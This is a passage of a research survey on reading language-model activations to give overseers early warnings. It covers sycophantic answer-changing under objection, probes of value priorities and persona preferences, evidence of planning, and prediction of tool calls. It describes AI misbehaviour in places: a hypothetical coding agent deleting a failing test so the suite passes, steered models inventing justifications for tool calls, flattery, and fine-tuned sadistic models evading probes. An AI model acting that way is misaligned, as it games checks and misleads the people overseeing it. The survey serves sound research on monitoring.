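Objecting to a model's answers raises its accuracy when a, the share of first answers that are right, is below c / (c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers it corrects and k is the share of right answers it abandons. For Qwen3-4B with long replies, c was 43.2% and k was 13.6%, so objections help as long as fewer than 76% of the first answers are right. The model started at 66% and gained 5.7 points. When replies were limited to 96 tokens, it corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which could be due to chance.

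He and colleagues derive the same fraction in a different way. If a model corrects wrong answers at a constant rate c and abandons right ones at a constant rate k each time a user objects, its accuracy approaches c / (c + k), whatever it was at the start. For Gemini 1.5 Flash on mathematics questions, they estimate that repeating "Are you sure?" indefinitely would lower accuracy from 41% to 26%.

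Larger models seem to do better. In the eight-model study, the smallest Qwen model lost right answers at five times the rate at which it corrected wrong ones, while the ratio for the 14-billion-parameter version was 0.7. Because these are ratios of rates, a model with a ratio below 1 can still lose more right answers than it gains if most of its first answers were right.

Making a model less likely to change its answers can do harm, because it may also keep more of its wrong ones. When Lee steered Qwen3-4B towards keeping its answers, the share of right answers it abandoned fell from 6.1% to zero, but the share of wrong answers it corrected fell from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy did not change. Lee did not let the model reason before its final answer, the condition in which abandoning right answers and correcting wrong ones are most closely linked.

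Dies and colleagues point out that a wrong belief that resists all counterevidence would be very stable, so high stability is not good in itself. Yao and colleagues suggest a better standard: a model should keep a firm answer when the objection contains no reason or alternative, give more weight to a credible source than to a discredited one, and yield less when its answer was firmer. None of their 13 models did all three, but each behavior appeared in at least one model.

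The most useful warning for an overseer would separate good changes of answer from bad ones. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* comes closest to testing whether activations can provide one. Gemma 3 27B answered trivia questions, judged its own answers and then tried again, which raised its accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%. Among the wrong answers that the model changed, a probe on activations from just after the first answer predicted which changes would succeed with an AUROC of 0.61, while the model's stated confidence and output probabilities did no better than chance. The same activations were far better at predicting whether the model would judge its answer to be wrong, with an AUROC of 0.99.

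## Which value wins when two conflict

Choices between values often have no answer key. For example, when a user asks for an opinion on a friend's weak poem, a model can put honesty or kindness first, and people disagree about which it should choose. Researchers therefore often can't check whether the model should have kept its position, as they can when a user talks it out of a factual answer. They can still try to predict which value the reply will follow, and whether later replies will follow it too.

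### Three senses of holding a value

Saying that a model holds honesty as a value can mean three things:

- **Recognising:** its activations register that honesty is at stake in the request about the poem.
- **Favouring:** its reply to this request puts honesty ahead of kindness.
- **Holding to it:** it also puts honesty first in other requests, and when the user argues for kindness.

A model that flatters the friend may well have recognised that honesty was at stake. If it criticises the poem frankly instead, it may still switch to flattery as soon as the user mentions that the friend is fragile.

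Recognition of a value is the easiest to find in activations. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained probes for ten values, such as curiosity and equality, on abstract descriptions of each value. In six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, the probes gave higher scores to stories and written reasoning behind decisions when these involved the matching value than when they involved other values. A high score doesn't show that a model favours the value, because a story about the dangers of curiosity would probably also score high on curiosity. But the probes' directions do affect what a model favours, since adding one to the activations made the model choose the action that fitted the value more often. The researchers tested this only on choices where the model was not already nearly certain.

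### From judged responses to a priority margin

Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, measure favouring. Their starting point is the "constitution" that some developers write for a model, which specifies how to trade off values such as honesty, harmlessness and helpfulness. Their method has seven steps:

1. Write requests that put two values in conflict without naming them. One user, for example, wants instructions for knocking down a wasp nest that same night, which sets helpfulness against harmlessness.
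2. Add a sentence to the model's standing instructions that puts one of the two values first. In other runs, use a sentence that puts the other value first.
3. Have the model respond. A second model, Kimi K2.6, scores from 0 to 100 how well the response preserves each value. The difference between the scores, from −100 to 100, is the judged outcome.
4. For each pair of values *i* and *j*, train a linear probe to predict the judged outcome from the activations. Scale its weights to length 1 to get a direction wᵢⱼ.
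5. Find the single axis *a* that best captures what these directions have in common.
6. Give each value a number, its loading λ. The difference between two loadings should match how far the pair's direction points along the shared axis. The fit minimizes Σ [a·wᵢⱼ − (λᵢ − λⱼ)]², with the loadings adding up to zero.
7. For a new request with activation *h*, compute its position on the axis, z = a·h, and then the priority margin:

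priority margin for i over j = (λᵢ − λⱼ) × z

A positive margin predicts that the response will favour value *i*.

In an invented example, researchers have judged responses for two pairs of values. The direction for harmlessness over helpfulness points 0.6 along the shared axis, and the direction for honesty over helpfulness points 0.3. Loadings of 0.3 for harmlessness, 0 for honesty and −0.3 for helpfulness fit both results. They also give a difference of 0.3 between harmlessness and honesty, although nobody has judged a response to a conflict between those two.

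| Pair | Difference in loadings | Margin if z = 2 | Margin if z = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness over helpfulness | 0.6 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| Honesty over helpfulness | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Harmlessness over honesty | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 |

With z = 2, harmlessness ranks first by margin, honesty second and helpfulness last. With z = −1, the order reverses. Only z changes from one request to the next, so honesty can never come first in this example. A method with a single axis therefore shifts all the priorities together and can't set each one separately.

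Che and Wu also tried adding a second axis, but it changed the AUROC by at most 0.017. They centred the activations separately for each pair and each version of the priority sentence. The margins can therefore rank responses within a pair, but a margin twice as large for another pair doesn't mean a preference twice as strong.

### How well the margin predicts a response

Che and Wu read the activations of three Qwen2.5 models at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the response would go against the stated priority. They tested three pairs of values: harmlessness and helpfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and privacy and autonomy. The predictions had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.88, compared with 0.68 to 0.70 for a text classifier. For this test, they found the axis without using the pair being tested, but they used judged responses from that pair to set the sign and scale of the reading.

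The text classifier is a weak baseline because it only counts words and pairs of words. A predictor given only which value came first in the prompt reached 0.69–0.72, so the classifier learned almost nothing useful from the request. A language model that read the prompt would be a stronger baseline. When both methods could use the full response, the gap narrowed, with scores of 0.87–0.92 against 0.83–0.86.

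Che and Wu trained the readouts on prompts with a priority sentence, but the readouts also worked on plain requests without one, with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.79 from the prompt alone. The text classifier scored 0.47 to 0.54 on these requests, about the same as guessing, so the readouts must detect more than the instruction.

The loadings are meant to allow predictions for pairs with no judged responses. In this stricter test, Che and Wu read the activations over the whole response, and the average AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.81 across five models. When one of the values was helpfulness or autonomy, the predictions were nearly as good as those of probes trained on the pair itself. They were weaker when both values were protective, such as honesty and privacy.

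This may be because the shared axis seems mainly to separate doing what the user wants from protecting something else, and a conflict between honesty and privacy has a protective value on each side. Directions for pairs that include helpfulness or autonomy point 0.33 to 0.65 along the axis, but those for pairs of protective values point only 0.00 to 0.32. Conflicts between protective values also have less clear outcomes. In the Qwen models, the judge found a clear winner in 46% of responses to the six added conflicts of this kind, compared with 81% for the original ten pairs.

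The sign of a loading difference matters most, because a wrong sign reverses every prediction for that pair. Using only the original ten pairs, the method got the sign for honesty and privacy wrong in 88% of resamples for Qwen2.5-14B. Privacy appeared in only one of those pairs, so its loading depended on a single comparison. With the six additional pairs, the method got the sign right in 97% of resamples for Qwen2.5-14B, but in only 51% for Mistral-7B.

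Che and Wu then steered Qwen2.5-7B by fixing its position on the axis while it read and wrote. On plain requests, they compared a strong push towards one value with an equally strong push towards the other. The judged outcome differed by an average of 42.8 points across eight pairs. Directions trained on the pair itself produced a difference of 59.0 points, while random directions produced 3.2. Directions from other pairs moved the outcome by more than 10 points the intended way in 86% of 90 combinations. This is further evidence that the researchers found one broad control rather than a separate one for each conflict.

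The margin predicts what a model will do with one request under one set of instructions. It doesn't distinguish a priority the model learned in training from one an operator wrote into the prompt. Without steering or a stated priority, Qwen2.5-7B favoured autonomy over privacy by about 72 points on average, so training had already given it strong tendencies. When a prompt states a priority, the margin reflects both the model's trained tendencies and the instruction.

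### A preference vector that follows the persona

When a model plays a character, the values it expresses may belong to the character. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that represents how much a model prefers a task. They showed Gemma 3 27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks at a time and recorded which one each model chose to complete. From these choices, they gave every task a utility, a number fitted so that tasks with higher utilities are chosen more often. They then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the activation at the end of each task prompt. The probe's weights are the "preference vector". This also measures what a model favours, but between tasks instead of named values.

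On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. To test whether the vector drives choices, the researchers added it to one task's tokens and subtracted it from the other's. In Gemma, this moved the probability of choosing a given task from about 0.01 to 0.99. The same methods didn't work on Qwen.

The researchers trained the probe on the models' normal assistant persona. They then prompted Gemma to play Damien Kross, a character who enjoys cruelty and whose preferences correlate negatively with the assistant's (−0.15). The probe's predictions for Kross correlated positively with Kross's preferences (+0.24), whereas they should have correlated negatively if the probe tracked only what the assistant would prefer. Among requests that Gemma carried out, the probe scored harmful ones 4.52 points below benign ones for the assistant and 1.15 points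 above them for Kross. A baseline that represented only the text of the conversations did not show this reversal. In Qwen, the gap narrowed but did not reverse.

The vector seems to track the preferences of the character the model is playing. An overseer couldn't assume that a high reading means a harmless preference, because the same reading can occur with a helpful task in one conversation and a cruel one in another. Truth probes have a similar problem during role-play.

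Gilg and colleagues examined the probes' errors for signs of the single hidden agent, with its own preferences, that some people imagine behind all of a model's characters. When a probe trained on one character mispredicted another, its predictions leaned towards the character it was trained on, and much less towards the assistant. This is evidence against the assistant being that hidden agent, but it doesn't rule out preferences that the probes can't detect.

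The probe can stop working when fine-tuning changes the model's character. After the researchers fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B to be sadistic, the original assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the new model's preferences. A probe trained on the sadistic model reached 0.71, so the preferences were still readable, but along a different direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, the assistant's probe worked better than the baseline on all 11 fine-tuned characters, including a misaligned one. It is unclear whether the difference comes from the model or the training method. An overseer may need to retrain the probe after training changes a model's values, which is also when a warning matters most.

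### The value axis and being on the right track

"Value" can also mean how likely the current path is to achieve the goal, a sense common in reinforcement learning and the one Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) use in *The Value Axis*. They built their axis for Qwen3-8B from 300 scripted conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 as feedback. In the first paragraph after the player discovered the rule, they subtracted the average activation before the rule was satisfied from the average after it.

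On competition math problems, activations were higher along this axis when the model wrote that its answer was correct, and lower just before it wrote words such as "Wait". Steering up the axis made the model correct itself less often, and steering down made it do so more often.

Jiang and colleagues also linked the axis to preference. They trained 50 versions of the model, each to pick a particular word from a list. That word had the highest reading on the axis in 21% of trials before training, about the same as chance, and in 36.2% after. The trained models wrote fewer comments in their code when told to use their preferred word in variable names, as they did when steered upwards along the axis.

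But Jiang and colleagues conclude that the axis tracks the model's confidence in its own path. It doesn't appear to measure how desirable the model finds the word. After training, the models picked the preferred word 88% of the time, but that word had the highest reading far less often. The word's reading increased only in the model's own response, not in the user's list. Steering to raise the word's reading in the list also didn't make the original model choose it more often.

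This makes the value axis a poor guide to which value wins. If a model flatters the friend about the poem, a high reading on the axis may reflect expected success, whether that means pleasing the user or something else. The reading doesn't identify the goal, and it doesn't measure whether the model holds a value in any of the three senses.

### Do values persist across requests?

Older research mostly inferred a model's values from its outputs, often by giving it questionnaires made for people. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) used 206 questions from the World Values Survey to test whether such answers are stable and whether they match the actions a model prefers. "Probing" in the title means questioning the model and reading its output probabilities or text, not its activations. Changing the wording of the prompt or the order of the options often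 changed the answer, though less in larger models.

They then had the models rate actions in everyday situations. For a question about the importance of family, one situation was a choice between taking in elderly parents and finding them a care home nearby. The correlation between a model's survey answers and its action ratings was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3. These ratings still measure only what a model approves of, not what it does. Che and Wu avoid part of this problem by training on judged responses, but they don't test whether a margin in one request predicts behaviour in another.

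A model's priorities also change with the kind of request. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models' questionnaire answers with their responses to concrete dilemmas. In the dilemmas, tradition and care for people close to oneself became more important relative to other values for all ten. When the prompt demanded an immediate choice under high stakes, security became more important in all ten and pleasure became less important. When asked to criticise independence or concern for all people, the models on average still defended them, but they readily criticised power and tradition. The study uses only outputs, and another model did the scoring.

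### Do values persist under argument?

*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) points out that studies of value conflicts have rarely followed the same conflict beyond a single response. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) measures persistence in simulated societies by comparing each simulated person's values in the first two conversations with their values over the whole history. By its strict criterion, values drifted in 1.9% of the people played by GPT-4o and 6.4% of those played by Gemma-4-E4B. Drift is harder to detect with this comparison because the whole history includes the first two conversations.

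Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Model vs. User*, come closest to measuring from activations whether a model holds to a value. They staged ten-turn conversations between an assistant and another model playing the user. Each conversation concerned a conflict between independence and security, or between concern for others and power. They pushed the assistant towards one value, using instructions or steering, while the user pushed towards the same value or the opposite one. After every response, they used a probe to score both values and subtracted one score from the other.

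Without any push, all three assistants tended to favour independence and concern for others. When the assistant and user pushed in opposite directions, the average score still favoured these values in 39 of 48 cases, regardless of which one was pushing for them. But a probe that scored these values slightly too high in every conversation would produce the same pattern. The researchers trained the probe on separate labelled texts and did not check its scores for conversations against human judgement.

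An average can also hide how quickly a value fades. In one condition, Qwen3-14B had instructions to favour independence while the user argued for security. The difference started at 2.10 in favour of independence, dropped to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the second turn, and stayed there. Under the same conditions, Llama-3.1-8B stayed between 0.55 and 0.83. The scores come from different models and probes, so they aren't directly comparable, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that a large initial difference will last.

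The probe may also be measuring something closer to recognition of a value than commitment to it. It was trained on texts labeled with the values they express, and it is applied to a conversation that includes the user's arguments. A response that discusses security at length before rejecting it might score high on security.

### An experiment that would test the margin

No study has yet shown that a priority margin predicts a later shift in values. Che and Wu list priorities that change over a conversation as a question for future work. Liscio and colleagues follow such changes, but they don't test whether an early reading predicts them. An experiment could combine the two approaches:

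1. Collect requests in which the model's first response clearly favours the same value, such as honesty over kindness.
2. Read the margin at the last token of the prompt, before that response.
3. Continue each conversation in several ways. In one version the user simply objects, in another the user gives a reason, and in a third the user asks a neutral follow-up question.
4. Have people, or a judge they have checked, score which value each later response favours. Record whether and when the favoured value changes.
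5. Give the model other requests with the same conflict in new conversations, and record which value it favours there.
6. Test whether the margin predicts these outcomes for requests and kinds of argument that the researchers left out of training.

The comparison should include only first responses with similar judged scores. Suppose two responses both favour honesty by 60 points, but the margins before them were 0.4 and 1.6. If the margin measures how firmly the model holds the priority, the model should give way more often in the conversation with the 0.4 margin.

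The most important baseline is repeated sampling. A small margin may only mean that the model would favour honesty in 12 of 20 attempts instead of all 20, which sampling would show without a probe. In Lee's experiments on factual answers, a probe alone never significantly beat the probability of the answer. The margin would have to improve on both the sampling rate and a language model's prediction from the text. The neutral follow-ups would show how many changes happen without any argument.

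A steering test could then check whether the margin has a causal effect. The researchers would keep the text of the first response fixed, raise or lower the model's position on the axis only while it processes that text, and then stop steering. If the user's arguments succeeded more often after lowering than after raising, that would suggest the state affects how well the priority survives. Repeating the test with the model in character would show whether the reading also works for a persona's priorities.

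## Plans and intended actions

The priority a model gives to a value matters most when the model acts on it. A coding agent that puts passing the tests above everything else may delete a failing test instead of fixing the code. Before the agent runs the command, an overseer would want to know that it is set on deleting the test.

### Predicting, representing and intending an action

An observer may be able to predict the deletion without looking at any activations, for example if the agent has deleted tests in nine of ten similar cases.

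The agent's activations may also represent a future state, in this case a project without the test. But the same representation could appear because the user wrote "don't delete the test".

Finally, the agent may intend to delete the test. The philosopher Michael Bratman treats an intention as a commitment that resists reconsideration. A person who intends to take the 8:15 train stops comparing trains and works out when to leave home. They wouldn't reconsider because of light rain, though they would if there were a strike. An agent with a comparable intention would look up the test's file path. If the file were write-protected, it would look for a way around the protection before reconsidering whether to repair the code instead.

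| Claim about the agent | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Its deletion of the test is predictable | Correct predictions in new cases, from any source |
| It represents the deletion as its own future action | Activations predict the deletion better than the request does, and changing them changes what the agent does |
| It intends the deletion | The representation also shapes the steps that lead there, and the agent keeps to the plan when conditions change slightly |

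*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines planning in a way that covers part of the last row. Under this definition, a model plans a word if its representation of the word causes it both to write the word later (forward planning) and to write a context that leads up to the word (backward planning). A model completing "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin" and later write it because of that representation. But it would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so this isn't backward planning. The definition doesn't require the plan to resist reconsideration.

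### Rhymes chosen in advance

The best-known evidence of planning comes from rhyming couplets. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes the follow-up tests, in which the researchers suppressed these features and added one for "green". The final word changed only if they did this at the line break. In a sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for a different word made the model end the line with that word 70% of the time. However, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems.

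Smaller models show less of this planning. Hanna and Ameisen first tested five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on a plan that spans two words. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" because the word after it will be "accountant". Only the largest model reliably chose "an" where it was needed. Features for the planned word were active before the article, and switching them off made "an" less likely. Multiplying their activity by five made "an" much more likely in cases the models had got wrong, while doing the same to random features didn't help.

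At the end of a couplet's first line, the same researchers weakened the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for another. The larger models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Without steering, they managed to rhyme at all about 60% of the time. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from both the steered and the original lines and had the steered model fill it in. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both, so the words written under steering didn't prepare for the new rhyme any better than the original words did.

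Jacopin repeated the experiment at the line break on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Adding a feature for a new rhyme word changed the rhyme only when done at the end of the prompt, right before the rhyme. At the line break, it usually made the model start the line with that word instead (703 of 720 samples). Replacing the entire activation at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. These models apparently choose the rhyme when they reach it, or at least not at the line break.

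*What's the plan?* (2026) uses a similar two-part definition and reports evidence of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, so the size at which planning starts is still disputed. Probes provide weaker evidence of planning than steering does. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that probes read the rhyme best at the last word of the first line and at the line break. But that last word fixes the rhyme, so a probe can find the rhyme there whether or not the model has chosen a word for the second line.

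### Properties of a whole response

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for plans that cover an entire response. They trained small neural networks, called probes, on activations from the end of the prompt in eight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each probe predicted one of six properties of the coming response: its length, the number of reasoning steps, which animal a story would introduce, the option chosen in a multiple-choice question, whether an answer would be right, or whether the model would judge a statement correctly. The probes beat chance on all six properties, including on a second dataset for each task. They also predicted a response's length far better than the models did when asked to estimate it.

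The probes' readings for the animal and for correctness became less accurate as the models wrote, then recovered towards the end. Dong and colleagues interpret this as the models starting with a broad plan, then attending to local wording, then gaining a clearer view of the goal. They count any successful prediction from the prompt as planning, and leave open whether the models use the information the probes detect.

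Hanna and Ameisen tested this for the animals. They repeated the probing on Llama-3-8B, with similar accuracy. They then took two prompts that led to different animals and copied the activations at the last token of the first prompt into the second, at every layer. The model wrote the first prompt's animal less than 10% of the time, and in most cases the animal didn't change. This shows that the activations from which the probe predicted the animal mostly didn't determine it. The experiment doesn't rule out a plan, because the model could still draw on the earlier tokens of the second prompt.

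Information about later text also seems to appear quite late. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the next paragraph from activations at a paragraph break in Llama 3.2 3B. The reconstructions were about as similar to the real paragraph as text that a model wrote after seeing the paragraph's first five tokens. In a test on Gemma 2 9B with two paragraphs on different topics, they reconstructed text from activations around the break and measured its similarity to the second paragraph. The similarity was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. They call the model "relatively myopic", though it may not have needed to represent the second topic earlier if it could retrieve the topic from the prompt later.

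A model can also represent several possible continuations at once. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information a model's states before the output share with its later states. How far ahead this information reached depended on the task, and the states also held information about correct continuations that the model didn't go on to write. So an overseer who finds a possible future action in the activations can't assume the model has chosen it.

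### Tool calls before the reasoning starts

A tool call is closer to the actions that concern an overseer. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) asked whether reasoning models decide to call a tool before or during their reasoning. They tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two sets of requests. In When2Call, the right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or say that the tools can't help. The set from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) mixes simple requests that a tool can handle with requests that none of the tools can.

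A linear probe read one activation just before the first reasoning token and predicted whether the model would call a tool. Its AUROC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and request set, and above 0.95 in three. Probes at later positions scored lower at first, reached their lowest scores about 5% of the way through the reasoning, and were close to perfect by the end. The prediction made before the reasoning matched the one made at the end more than 80% of the time. Agreement was lower for gpt-oss-20b, which the researchers tested separately.

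The researchers suggest that the reasoning causes the dip by introducing uncertainty. A simpler possibility is that, as with early readings of answers, a single-token probe does worse within the reasoning even if the model's preference hasn't changed. Where the early and late readings disagree, it is also unclear whether the reasoning changed the decision or the early reading was wrong.

To test whether the models use this information, the researchers took the difference between the average activations before responses with a tool call and before responses without one. They then steered the models along this difference, towards or away from a tool call. The table shows how many of 100 new requests changed outcome at the strongest steering setting.

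| Model and requests | Tool call prevented | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no outcomes, so the effect isn't just from disrupting the model. But the researchers steered throughout the prompt and response. The experiment therefore shows that the direction influences tool calls, but doesn't show that the state before the reasoning determines them. Qwen3-4B was also easier to steer when it reasoned first. The strongest steering induced a call in 62% of When2Call requests with reasoning and 29% without it. One explanation is that a longer response gives the steering more tokens to act on.

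Under steering, the reasoning often justified the new outcome. When a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" and the only tool could set the volume, the model normally replied that it couldn't play music. With steering, its reasoning included the same mismatch but added that the user might mean the volume, and the model set the volume to 100.

Two other language models, acting as judges, compared the steered responses with the normal ones. They agreed on a description for 58 When2Call requests where steering induced a call by Qwen3-4B. They found invented facts or intentions in 53 of these, and in the other five the model acknowledged a constraint but dismissed it. In 18 of 27 cases where steering prevented a call, the judges mainly found much more hesitation. For example, Qwen3-4B normally searched for a hair salon in Pleasanton, but under steering it hesitated over the missing state and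 finally asked the user for it. The evidence for made-up justifications therefore comes mostly from induced calls.

### Needing a tool and using one

Whether a model needs a tool differs from whether it will call one. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a set of tasks that range from trivial, such as "20 + 20", to almost impossible without a tool, such as arithmetic with trillions. They counted a tool as necessary if the model failed without it. A linear probe on activations at the end of the prompt predicted whether a tool was necessary with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 in six models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters.

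The models nevertheless called tools on many tasks they could do alone. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Sun and colleagues then used the probe to choose the first sentence of each response, which stated either that the model could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool. This cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by an average of 1.7 points. In a separate comparison, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell much further, from 79.5% to 69.7%.

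In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained one probe for whether a model needs a tool and another for whether it uses one. They counted a tool as necessary if the model failed at least once in ten attempts without it. Need and use did not match on 26.5 to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8 to 41.8% of factual questions, depending on the model. Qwen3-8B made an unnecessary call on 38% of arithmetic problems, while Llama-3.2-3B failed to make a necessary one on 39%.

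Both quantities were often readable, but in the last layers, at the token where the model starts its response, the two probe directions were nearly at right angles. Cheng and colleagues traced each error to either a failure to recognise the need or a failure to act on it once recognised. Most were failures to act, including many where the probe for need was very confident. They call this a "knowing-doing gap".

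Some of this follows from the method, because the researchers treat the need probe's output as what the model recognises, and they trained that probe to match the true need. The more accurate the probe, the more errors the method assigns to the second stage. The right angle isn't always surprising either, because the two outcomes can be almost unrelated, as with Gemma 4 in Kumaran's experiment. Llama-3.2-3B called the calculator on 25% of the arithmetic problems where it needed one and on 31% of those where it didn't.

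A decodable signal may also not amount to knowledge, because a probe could detect a long calculation without the model having any estimate of its own ability. The weaker signal on factual questions fits this explanation, since their wording gives little indication of how hard they are. An unnecessary call also isn't always a failure to act on knowledge. If the prompt doesn't penalise using a calculator, a model loses nothing by checking a sum it could do alone.

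A probe for need predicts poorly what a model will do, but it is still useful. When Cheng and colleagues forced or blocked tool calls according to the probe, the mismatch for Qwen3-8B fell from 41.6% to 9.4% on new arithmetic problems and from 30.5% to 19.9% on factual questions.

### Several moves ahead

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b navigate mazes and open grids that it could see in full as text. The model moved up, down, left or right, one step at a time, until it reached a goal square.

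Their probe predicted ten moves at once from the activations at three tokens, so it could not use its earlier predictions to guess later moves. The researchers scored it by how often the first *N* moves were all correct. With four possible moves, random guessing succeeds 0.25ᴺ of the time, which is 25% for one move and about 0.1% for five.

The best probe correctly predicted the next move 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards. Readings after reasoning were also more accurate for sequences of up to four moves. Earlier readings were more accurate for sequences of five or more, but only 7.3% accurate for five moves and 3.8% for seven. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations from the layout of the grid towards the next move. Consistent with this, another probe reconstructed the grid with 75% accuracy before reasoning and 60% afterwards.

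The probe's score of 66.5% seems low for a reading taken just before the move. By then, the model's output gave the chosen move a probability close to 1, which the researchers give as their reason for not using that probability to measure uncertainty. The probe therefore missed some of the available information, and the drop at longer distances may also reflect its limits.

Random guessing is a weak comparison for the longer sequences. An agent crossing an open grid often repeats the same move, so a predictor that guessed "move right" five times in a row would sometimes be correct without any knowledge of a plan. The agent's moves also mostly followed a shortest path to the goal, with 97% doing so on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. A route-finding program that saw only the grid could probably predict many of these moves, though it would often have to choose between equally good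 ones.

The researchers checked that the probe wasn't solving the maze itself. If it had been, larger probes should have done consistently better, and they didn't. The researchers couldn't change the agent's moves by altering activations at a single layer at the tokens they had probed. Altering activations across all layers had an effect only at the tokens describing the grid or just before the move.

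### The request or the plan?

A probe at the end of the prompt may only be detecting something about the request that makes an action likely, just as a correctness probe may only be detecting that a question is hard. For example, some requests in When2Call come with no tools. A probe could correctly predict that the model won't call a tool on these requests by detecting the empty tool list, without reading a plan.

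| Study | What the probe predicts | Control for the request | Effect of changing activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Six properties of the response | A second dataset for each task | Not tested; swaps by Hanna and Ameisen rarely transferred the animal |
| Esakkiraja and colleagues | Tool calls | None | Changed 11 to 79% of outcomes at the strongest setting |
| Sun and colleagues | Need for a tool | A probe trained on task difficulty | Not tested |
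| Cheng and colleagues | Need for a tool, and tool calls | None | Steering could change the call |
| Arghal and colleagues | The next ten moves | Random guessing, and probes of different sizes | Only with changes across all layers |

Sun and colleagues come closest to testing the objection. They trained a second probe to separate easy tasks from hard ones, regardless of whether the model had succeeded, and used it to control tool calls in Qwen3-4B. At a similar number of calls, accuracy was 82.2% with this probe and 84.8% with their original probe, which was trained on the model's own failures. The second probe had fewer training examples, so the original's small advantage is uncertain, and they say they can't rule out surface cues. The original probe also did less well on real search questions, with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.80.

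None of the five studies compares its probe with a language model that predicts the action from the same prompt. Another useful comparison would be to predict one model's behaviour from another model's activations, as Ashuach and colleagues did for correctness. If Llama's activations predicted Qwen's tool calls as well as Qwen's own did, the probe would be relying on information in the request.

Interventions can address part of the objection without a text baseline. In the experiments on "an accountant" and on Claude's rhymes, changing a representation of a later word changed the words before it. This is better evidence of a plan than any of the probe scores, but it concerns word choice, not an action with consequences.

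### How firmly is a plan held?

These studies don't measure whether a plan resists reconsideration. The closest measure is how much steering it takes to change an outcome. On When2Call, steering at strengths of 4, 8 and 12 induced Qwen3-4B to call a tool in 16%, 38% and 62% of cases. The model may have been most committed to not calling a tool in the cases that required the most steering, but Esakkiraja and colleagues don't report whether the probe's score predicted which cases these were. In the salon example, steering prevented a tool call to which the probe had given a probability of 0.9992, so a confident prediction doesn't guarantee that the action is hard to change.

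Steering is also an unusual kind of pressure, since Bratman's account concerns pressure from reasons, such as a new obstacle or a slightly better alternative. Persistence alone doesn't show an intention, because an agent that recalculates the best move at every step will also stay on course while nothing changes.

Researchers could use the grid world to test whether a probe measures an agent's intention or only predicts its route. They could let an agent start along one of two equally short routes and then shorten the other. As a control, they would put a fresh agent on the same square, with no record of the earlier moves. If the fresh agent switches when the other route is one step shorter, and the first agent switches only when it is four steps shorter, the three-step difference measures how strongly the first agent holds to its route. A probe reading from the start of the journey would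 measure intention only if it predicted both this difference and the route.

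## Using the signals as early warnings

A probe that could predict when a coding agent will delete a failing test would work as an alarm only if the prediction came early enough for someone to act on it. Someone would also have to set the score threshold in advance, and false alarms would have to be rare enough that people don't start to ignore them. The overseer would also need a response that improves the outcome.

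The lead an overseer needs depends on that response. When Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B whether a sum was even, the model was committed to its answer about 17 tokens before writing it. At 50 tokens per second, that is about a third of a second, which is enough time for software to stop the model but not for a person to read anything. Probes can also shorten the lead because they often detect the commitment boundary late. In Han and colleagues' name puzzles, probes could read the final answer only when the model was about to write it. A priority margin can be computed from the prompt alone, before the response starts, but its AUROC at that point was at most 0.88.

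With agents, a simple alternative to reading activations is to check the text of each command. The software around an agent runs a command only after the model has finished writing it, so it can check the text first. A reading from activations is useful if it catches something this check would miss, or if stopping the model earlier saves work.

### Why most alarms can be false

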